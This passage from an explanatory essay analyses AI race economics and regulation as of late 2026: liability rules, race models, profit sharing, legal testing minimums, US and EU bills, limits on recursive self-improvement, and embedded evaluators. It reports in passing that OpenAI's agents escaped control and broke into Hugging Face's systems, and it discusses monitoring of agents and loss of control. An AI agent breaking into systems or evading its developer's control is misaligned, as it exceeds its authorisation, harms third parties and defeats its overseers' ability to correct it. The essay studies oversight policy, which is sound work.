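At that point the premium is effectively a tax on risk, and someone has to estimate the risk correctly. A tax on conduct would be simpler. If each firm in the example had to pay $23 billion for every three months its testing fell short of 21 months, it would never gain by testing less. A firm that skipped all its tests would owe $161 billion, which it could afford. But the government would have to know that 21 months is the right length, and a firm could let the 21 months pass without testing very hard. A flat tax on each model or on computing power would avoid these difficulties but wouldn't reward testing, since a firm would owe the same however long it tested.

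### What victims can claim in 2026

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system must usually prove negligence, and courts rarely grant large punitive damages, as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains. Some courts have begun to apply the law on defective products to AI. One allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developer of the chatbot service Character.AI, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. California dropped liability provisions from its 2025 AI safety law after the technology industry lobbied against the bill (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

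Members of Congress have proposed changes in both directions:

- The RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).
- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn, and would include strict liability (National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).
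- The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would require developers and the businesses that use their systems to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes.
- The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
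- The SAFE AI Act, a broader draft on AI safety, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The last two fit the summer's events best. Hugging Face was not an OpenAI customer when OpenAI's agents broke in, so a rule that protected only customers would not have helped it. But most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. Even then, a developer could pay for a catastrophe only up to what its assets and insurance could cover.

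The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company would need another legal basis if an AI agent broke into its systems. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

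None of these laws would hold a developer liable for the harm it causes by pushing its rivals to move faster. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead. No court would make Meta pay for the harm that OpenAI's system then caused.

### The suicide region

Penalties make an unsafe release more expensive. A government or a treaty could also make winning less valuable. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a race between two players to explain why this might be necessary. The player that deploys AGI first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

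- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe when the leader deploys it.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each player.
- I is what the leader spends on deployment.
- S is the follower's share of the value.

Their average payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so a player can ignore it when choosing between the two. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there race even though they expect to lose by it.

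For example, let I be 1, D be 10, π be 80% and S be zero. Leading is better than following when V is above 1.25, but it has a positive expected value only when V is above 3.75. If V is 2, the leader loses 1.4 on average and the follower loses 2, so each player would rather lead. A worse catastrophe widens the range of V in which players prefer to lead despite an expected loss. If D is 100, that range extends from 1.25 to 26.25.

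If neither player deployed, both would get zero, so a player that could trust its rival to wait would do better by waiting too, as in a stag hunt. Tan leaves this option out because the model describes a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to deploy. The suicide region is thus a reason to change the players' expectations as well as their payoffs.

Tan proposes that a developer deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. But in the formulas, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. The deposit must then be twice D, or 20 in the example, to make the leader wait as long as is best for the two players together. Tan admits that nobody could afford such a deposit when D is the cost of global ruin. A deposit of 4 would be enough if the leader were certain to lose it for deploying without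 a certificate. Both figures count only the two players' losses and would be higher if they included other people's.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the value. In the example, the suicide region disappears when the follower gets 40%.

The best-known plan for sharing the profits from AI is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits if they ever pass a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Signing costs a company little today, since few expect to earn that much, and it may bring goodwill.

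The original proposal would use the money for the benefit of humanity, whereas in Tan's calculation it goes to the rival. If the leader in the example gives 40% of the value to charity, it will still deploy once V is above 2.1, but if it gives the same 40% to the follower, it waits until V is above 6.25, because the follower now has something to gain by letting the leader win.

The promise may also be hard to enforce against a company that has become richer than most countries. And a contract cannot divide some of what players want from winning, such as military power.

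Even a generous share for the follower may not prevent a race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose that V is 2 and the follower gets 40%. If both players think any AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, each prefers to follow. If each thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, each prefers to lead, to prevent what it sees as the more dangerous AGI. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, and leading developers often justify racing this way.

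In the testing example, sharing the prize removes an incentive that liability leaves in place, which is to test less in order to win the other firm's business. If the firms shared all the business that one might win from the other, they would test for 6 months, as a firm without a rival would. If they also had to insure $4 trillion of harm, they would test for 12 months, compared with 9 under the insurance rule alone.

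### A matchmaker that charges a fee

Deposits, taxes and treaties all need an authority to enforce them, and no such authority covers the whole world. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) therefore proposes an organisation that developers would join because it makes them money. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others.

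The matchmaker would work as follows:

1. It finds two developers that could both gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries, and arranges the deal.
2. The deal speeds up both developers, which leaves less time for safety research. The matchmaker estimates the extra expected harm and charges that amount as a fee.
3. It spends the fees on safety research, which raises the chance that a future AGI is safe.
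4. As this chance rises, a player needs a smaller prize before leading has a positive expected value. The suicide region shrinks and eventually closes.

Taking part is voluntary. Developers join if the fee is smaller than both their gain from cooperating and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko expects both conditions to hold easily for large developers but doesn't estimate the amounts.

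We can test this with Kapelko's formula. Suppose two developers are worth $1 trillion each, their value grows by 30% a year, and a deal would raise it by 10%, a gain of $200 billion between them. The deal brings AGI eight months closer by the formula. A catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. If a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the fee is $67 billion and the developers join. At 2 percentage points, the fee is $667 billion and they refuse.

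The developers would refuse whenever a year of research is worth more than 0.6 points. A more profitable deal wouldn't help, because it would speed them up more and raise the fee in the same proportion. The matchmaker would lose its members just when time for safety research is most valuable. It could attract them with a lower fee, but that fee would cover only part of the harm its deals do.

The leading developer has another reason to refuse. Kapelko divides the gain equally, so if one developer is worth $1.5 trillion and the other $0.5 trillion, each gains $100 billion. The leader goes from being three times as valuable as its rival to 2.7 times as valuable, which helps the rival catch up in a race where the winner takes nearly everything.

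Developers that have met through the matchmaker might also make their next deal without it. Kapelko proposes excluding developers that do this from future deals. With a $67 billion fee, each developer saves about $33 billion by bypassing the matchmaker once but loses about $67 billion for each later deal it misses. The threat of exclusion deters a developer that expects more deals, but not one that expects to win the race first.

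The money must also pay for research that makes AI safer without making it much more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the research also advances capabilities, arranging more deals never closes the suicide region in time. In a stricter version of the calculation, if any of the research advances capabilities, a large enough number of deals makes matters worse. Kapelko would fund only projects that score low on a measure of how closely they track general capabilities, but concedes that researchers still dispute how to classify some work on understanding models' internals. RLHF is also hard to classify, because it began as alignment research and made language models much more useful.

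Finally, Kapelko's proof that the region closes assumes that the follower gets some share of the prize. With the earlier values and a 1% share, the region closes only if the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.1%. If the follower gets nothing, the region closes only if there is no risk.

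## Can the law set a minimum directly?

A legal minimum forbids unsafe settings, whereas a developer facing a tax or a claim for damages can still choose one and pay. The minimum also binds rivals, which removes one of the main reasons for choosing an unsafe setting.

### A minimum compared with a price

In the testing example, even firms that had to pay for all the harm would stop testing after 18 months, three months too early, because paying for harm doesn't stop a rival from taking their business while they wait. If a law made both firms test for 21 months, neither would lose business to the other by waiting. Each would pay only the $56 billion for its tests.

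Neither firm would test for longer than the law demanded. Another three months would again cost a firm $23 billion in tests and lost business, because its rival wouldn't have to follow, and would save it less than $1 billion. The legislature therefore has to choose the minimum well. Compared with a 21-month minimum, a 12-month minimum would leave society about $85 billion worse off for each system, and a 30-month minimum about $10 billion worse off. In this example it is better to err on the long side, provided users lose little by waiting.

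A firm that skipped its tests while its rival obeyed would gain about $121 billion. A fine of $1 million a day, the amount in one bill before Congress, would come to $0.64 billion over 21 months, or about half a percent of the gain. A court could count several violations at once, but it would need about 190 to make cheating unprofitable.

The power to keep a system off the market is a stronger deterrent. If the authorities can block its release until the firm has tested it, the firm gains nothing by skipping the tests, and it can't hide a public release. This power is less useful against a firm that tests carelessly, or one that secretly uses the system to speed up its own research and never releases it.

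### What a rule can fix

Rules for AI developers come in several kinds. In this list, each leaves the company less freedom than the one before:

- Disclosure: the company must publish its safety settings but can choose any it likes.
- Risk assessment: the company must estimate the danger before a certain step, such as training or release, but may then go ahead.
- Audit: an outsider checks the company's estimate, or checks that the company does what it promised.
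- Approval: the company can't release a model until an authority accepts the remaining risk.
- Limits on growth: an authority also restricts how fast capabilities may rise, including those of models that the company hasn't released.

Under a disclosure rule, both firms in the testing example could truthfully publish a testing time of zero. Disclosure could still help them keep an agreement, since each would see when the other stopped testing.

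The table places the main laws and proposals as of December 2026 on this scale. Details of the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, as described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Law or proposal | What it binds | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment and reduction for the most powerful models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
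| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and keeping to the company's own published policy | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and yearly audits; continuous outside assessment of the largest companies | US attorney general and participating states; Commerce Department in emergencies | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
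| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic outside evaluation | Commerce Department, through a federal court | Court order blocking the model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests before release or internal use; limits on growth | Commerce Department | Civil penalties; blocked release; emergency halt |
| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on growth | Government agencies or testers they license | Blocked release, training or internal use |

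### The laws already passed

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety policy for their most powerful models and follow it. A company that promises six months of testing in its policy and stops after three breaks the law, but one that promises nothing so definite can stop whenever it likes. The fine for breaking the policy therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

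New York's law is similar to California's but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The bill the New York legislature first passed would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, which was the part closest to a minimum.

The EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that don't. The code of practice explains how a developer can comply. Each company that signs it sets its own limits on acceptable risk and promises not to release a model that exceeds them, although the Commission can demand further measures. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, so it has to show in some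 other way that it complies with the Act.

A company with yearly sales of $100 billion would face a fine of up to $3 billion in Europe. That is far more than an American state can demand for a single violation, but a firm that stood to gain $121 billion could easily afford it. The Commission can also order a model's withdrawal, which would hurt such a firm more.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act makes a company's duties depend on its size. Under the July version, a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety policy, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor could inspect the company's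 unredacted records at any time.

One possible standard is whether the company has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard can accept a poor setting. Suppose that an untested system in the earlier example would bring society $3 trillion in benefits. Its 4% chance of a $50 trillion disaster is an average loss of $2 trillion, so the system would pass, even though $56 billion of testing would remove nearly all the danger. A better standard would also depend on whether the company could cheaply make the system safer.

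Under the July version, the Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the department would need a fresh finding to renew it. These orders could stop an emergency but are poorly suited to enforcing a long minimum, since covering 21 months would take about seven final orders in a row. The reporting duties may help catch problems earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident companies must report need not involve harm.

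Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but the new one leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. It still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic's own bill, which it circulated privately until Politico published it in October, is weaker in several respects. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. OpenAI's escaped agents did little financial damage, so the government would have needed evidence of much worse harm to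 come to stop them under this bill.

The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". But Hashim praises the bill's provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

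The two bills from early December 2026 come closer to setting a true minimum. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model before release, based on assessments by independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, and models would have to meet government standards before a company used them internally or released them. It is therefore the only one of the four bills that would clearly require approval for a model that a company does not release. The sponsors call their plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

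The SAFE AI Act's standards would apply only after an 18-month delay, so a company that produced a new frontier model every four months would finish four more before then. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Amodei's November principles are stricter than the bill his company, Anthropic, had circulated a month earlier. They would let the government block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. He also wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas the bill would have overridden several state laws. Anthropic had already said it would revise that part. Amodei considers voluntary measures an incomplete solution, because one careless company is enough to endanger the public.

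### Speed limits

A company could pass every test and still advance faster than safety research. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's last two principles, which address this problem. One is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, such as a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop later ones. The other would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

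The SAFE AI Act draft would give similar powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The center could make companies state and obey limits on capability growth or on the inputs to development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

A simple formula shows how much a waiting period would slow development. Suppose that a generation of models takes T weeks to develop with the newest model's help, and that research goes k times as fast with the newest model as with the previous one. A wait of w weeks then stretches each generation to

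T + w(1 − 1/k) weeks

If T is 17 and k is 2, Anthropic's voluntary two-week wait adds one week, or about 6%. A 17-week wait would add eight and a half weeks, or 50%. The added delay grows as AI takes over more of the research. If k rises to 10, the 17-week wait would add about 15 weeks.

Even a short wait would matter if development became extremely fast. With k at 10 and generations of two weeks, a two-week wait would nearly double the time between models. Anthropic's rule therefore does little at the present pace but could slow a sudden acceleration. A law would also have to cover use by competitors. Otherwise a company that released its new model would have to wait while its rivals used the model in their research.

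A limit on capability growth could favour some companies over others. If every company could improve by the same percentage each year, the leader would keep its lead indefinitely. A common ceiling that rose over time would let the others catch up, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. The leading companies would therefore have a reason to prefer the equal-percentage limit.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

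Most AI products pass through at least two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and another firm adapts it for a hospital, a bank or a law office. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak rule for the adapting firm alone can make the finished product less safe, even though that firm is closest to the customer.

In their model, the regulator first announces minimum levels of safety. The developer then invests in the AI model's safety and performance, the adapting firm adds to both, and the two share the revenue. The developer knows that the adapting firm must meet its own minimum before selling the product, so the developer can do less safety work and leave the adapting firm to make up the difference.

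A simplified version with safety alone shows the effect. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in 40, which the firms split equally. A firm's cost is the square of the number of points it adds. Without regulation, the adapting firm adds 10 points, because an eleventh would cost it 21 and earn it only 20. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 10, so the product ends up with 20 points.

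Now suppose the law requires at least 16 points of safety in the finished product but none from the developer. The developer can add nothing and still be sure of 16 points. Its share of the revenue falls from 400 to 320, but it saves the 100 it used to spend, so its profit rises from 300 to 320. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety by 4 points.

| Minimum | Developer adds | Adapting firm adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
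|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| 16 for the finished product | 0 | 16 | 16 | 320 | 64 |
| 20 for the developer | 20 | 10 | 30 | 200 | 500 |
| 20 for the developer, 40 for the finished product | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 400 |

The rule for the finished product backfires in this version when the minimum is between 15 and 20 points. Below 15, the developer earns more by not changing its behavior. Above 20, the product has to be safer than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs in a broad class of games with quadratic costs like these. Backfiring never occurs when the regulator targets only the developer.

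With suitable minimums for both firms, safety doubles and both earn more. Without them, each firm holds back because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in. The minimums let each firm count on the other to do its part, as a common testing period does for two racing firms.

The model assumes that both firms always comply and that customers pay for safety. Firms would earn less from protecting people who aren't their customers, so they would have less reason to welcome a strict rule that required it. Still, the model gives a reason to worry about laws that regulate particular uses and leave developers alone. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing certain kinds of new duties on developers but let them keep regulating the firms that deploy AI. Without adequate federal standards for developers, weak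 state rules for deployers could have the effect that Laufer and colleagues describe.

### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration has resisted binding legislation while controlling some releases itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed.

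The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such a programme is voluntary in name only. The administration finished a framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it.

In September, Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" but later signed an accord on frontier safety with leading AI executives, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. In December, the White House's task force on advanced AI gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

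Informal control can delay a dangerous model, and it works sooner than a bill that takes 18 months to come into force. But a secret standard gives companies much less assurance than a public one, because a firm that suspects its rival of getting easier terms still has the same reason to hurry.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto any AI regulation they passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

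### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only rich companies could afford. A large company can pay for independent tests and a compliance department, but a ten-person start-up can't. The article also raises the concern that tests before release would drive out smaller firms that publish their models for anyone to download.

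Size thresholds answer part of this objection. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the smallest company required to pay for a yearly audit would already spend about $333 million a year on AI. A $10 million audit would add 3% to that. A start-up far below the threshold would be exempt, though the rules might start to apply to it just as it began to compete with the leaders. Models that anyone can download are harder to exempt, because their developer can't recall them if they turn out to be dangerous, so they can be tested effectively only before release.

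Leading companies may also use their influence to keep rules weak. Karpf argues that Amodei favours regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requirements for practices it has already adopted. Anthropic's leaked bill supports the suspicion that the company wanted to limit the government's power over its models. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, so the rules would have stayed fixed.

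In the two-firm example, capture remains a danger even if the companies sincerely want regulation. Both firms prefer a common 21-month minimum to no testing, but they would rather have 9 months and will lobby for it. A legislature that hears mostly from the companies could pass a rule that ends the race between them but leaves the public with a 1% chance of disaster. Because of this risk, companies shouldn't choose the number, but 1% would still be a large improvement on 8%, so capture is a poor reason to have no minimum.

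### Who could abuse the power to block a model?

An official who can block a model can also use that power to reward friends and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold up a company's model while approving a competitor's. It considers the danger greater under Trump because his administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract.

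In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground if they are unsafe. He proposed that the power to block a model cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also called for protection against political favouritism.

The FRONTIER Act's July version would require the government to give written reasons for every emergency order and send Congress a copy. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The Center for American Progress wants similar safeguards and would consider letting Congress overturn an order. Anthropic's bill offers developers more protection by requiring a court's permission first, but the delay could be dangerous if a model were already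 out of control.

Rejecting legislation would still leave the president with the power to restrict models, because the administration found a way to do so under existing law, with fewer safeguards than the FRONTIER Act would provide.

### Do regulators know enough?

Amodei acknowledges an objection associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs. A related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often can't predict a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. For these reasons Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws, which would reveal more about the risks before legislators wrote stricter rules. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify binding tests.

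A regulator would still have to learn a lot quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department office 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many of the office's other tasks, including licensing assessors, reviewing incident reports, deciding when a changed model counts as new, and advising on emergency orders. An office that lacked staff for this work might approve whatever the companies submitted.

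Private assessors could supply some of the missing expertise, but the regulator would still have to know enough to recognise a bad assessment. A legislature might set an acceptable level of risk and let the regulator update the tests. This is safer than writing a fixed list of tests into law when the technology changes every few months, but companies would know less about what the rules will require next year.

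### What would people lose by waiting?

Every delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, acknowledges this drawback in his argument for slowing down. If waiting costs users in the testing example so much that 12 months of testing is best, a 21-month minimum would leave society about $215 billion worse off for each system, because the extra nine months would cost much more than the reduction in risk was worth.

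This is a good argument against an unnecessarily long minimum, but not against having a minimum at all. Without a rule, the firms in the example don't test at all, and 12 months of testing would still be worth far more to society than it cost. A law can reduce the loss by letting firms release a model early for low-risk uses, if they can reliably block access to its dangerous abilities.

### Would China overtake?

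A national law binds only companies within its reach. If a third firm in the example operated abroad and tested nothing, each regulated firm would lose $105 billion of business to it over 21 months, assuming the same $15 billion for every three months of delay. Voters might also fear that a hostile government would control the most powerful AI.

The rule would still lower the danger. In the example, three untested systems carry a combined 12% chance of disaster. If the two regulated firms tested for 21 months and the foreign one didn't, the chance would fall to about 4%. The benefit would be smaller if the foreign firm took more risks once it saw a chance to lead.

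In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures that slow China down. He would block its access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, protect American models from theft, and stop competitors from training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The Washington Examiner article objects that earlier chip controls encouraged China to spend billions of dollars on its own semiconductor industry. If that industry catches up, export controls will give American companies less time for safety work, and the companies will lose more of their lead under a strict minimum.

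## How can anyone check which setting a developer uses?

A penalty deters cheating only when the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. In the testing example, a firm that secretly skips its tests gains $34 billion under the agreement to test for 9 months, and about $121 billion under the 21-month legal minimum. If inspectors discover only half of all violations, the penalties have to be twice as large as they would if discovery were certain. The table shows the smallest penalty that deters cheating, in billions of dollars.

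| Chance of discovery | 9-month agreement | 21-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 135 |
| 50% | 68 | 243 |
| 20% | 170 | 607 |
| 10% | 340 | 1,213 |

Better detection can therefore replace larger fines, and it has to when a firm couldn't pay the fine required. A firm worth $1 trillion can't pay $1.2 trillion, and no fine it could pay would enforce the 21-month minimum if the chance of discovery is below about 12%. Large fines also make inspectors' mistakes expensive. If inspectors wrongly accuse 1% of honest firms, a $243 billion fine costs an honest firm $2.4 billion on average, nearly as much as a month of testing.

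### What outsiders can see

Anyone can see when a company releases a model and which test results it publishes. A release date doesn't show when testing began, but a missing report or a very short gap between two releases is easy to notice.

Computing power is partly visible. A large data centre needs land, chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can estimate its size. They can't easily tell whether its processors are training a new model, running safety experiments or serving customers.

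Training methods, internal use of new models and monitoring of AI agents leave almost no trace outside the company. Anthropic pointed out in June 2026 that public tests can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. A racing company has good reason to hide such evidence. It could release models slowly while using stronger ones in its own research. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain the longer such progress stays hidden.

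Companies can publish internal figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of a company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But that estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would want someone else to check it.

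### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could do that checking. Anthropic's arrangement with METR works as follows:

- Access: six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
- Duties: Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
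- Reporting: METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive details.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. However, a bank supervisor reports to an agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR reports to the public.

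Inside access can make some settings easy to check. Suppose a rule requires the company in the earlier example to review 70% of its agents' actions, but it secretly reviews 40%. An evaluator who picks 100 actions at random from the company's logs will find that about 40 were reviewed, instead of about 70. The chance of confusing the two rates is well below 1%. Because cheating would almost certainly be discovered, a fine slightly above the $1.35 billion gain is enough to deter it. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the logs are complete, which requires access to the systems that produce them.

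The quality of a test is harder to check than its length, and an evaluator needs considerable skill to recognise a half-hearted one.

### What companies had put in place by December 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would pursue their own goals.

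Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It mentions early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

OpenAI had promised in September to admit embedded evaluators too. The companies that signed the White House accord that month pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Their pledge is looser, because an auditor who came once a year and saw only selected documents might satisfy it.

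In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

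METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

### Are the evaluators independent, and can they stop anything?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

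The first two problems have partial remedies. Anthropic plans to use several organisations, so one could notice what another had missed or played down. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test, readers don't have to rely entirely on the first team.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that takes no money from the company still has a reason to avoid offending it if the evaluator's work requires the company's permission.

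Evaluators' lack of authority is a more serious problem. METR can report that a model is dangerous but can't block its training or release. In the opening calculation, evaluators raise the chance of discovery, but someone else has to impose the penalty. For example, if Anthropic broke its published safety policy, a METR report might help California's attorney general bring a case, but the fine would be at most $1 million per violation.

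Anthropic could also end the arrangement. It has some reason not to, because sending the evaluators away would attract attention and might alarm customers, employees and rivals. But a company that expected to win the race within months might do it anyway. Amodei has proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, so that companies couldn't send them away.

### Computing power as a threshold

Regulators also need a way to decide which models to inspect. Many laws use the amount of computation used in training, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. A company can estimate this number before training starts, when it can't yet test the model's capabilities.

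The number of operations used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to its capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of these figures had generally been too high. A model can therefore be among the world's most capable and still fall below the Californian threshold.

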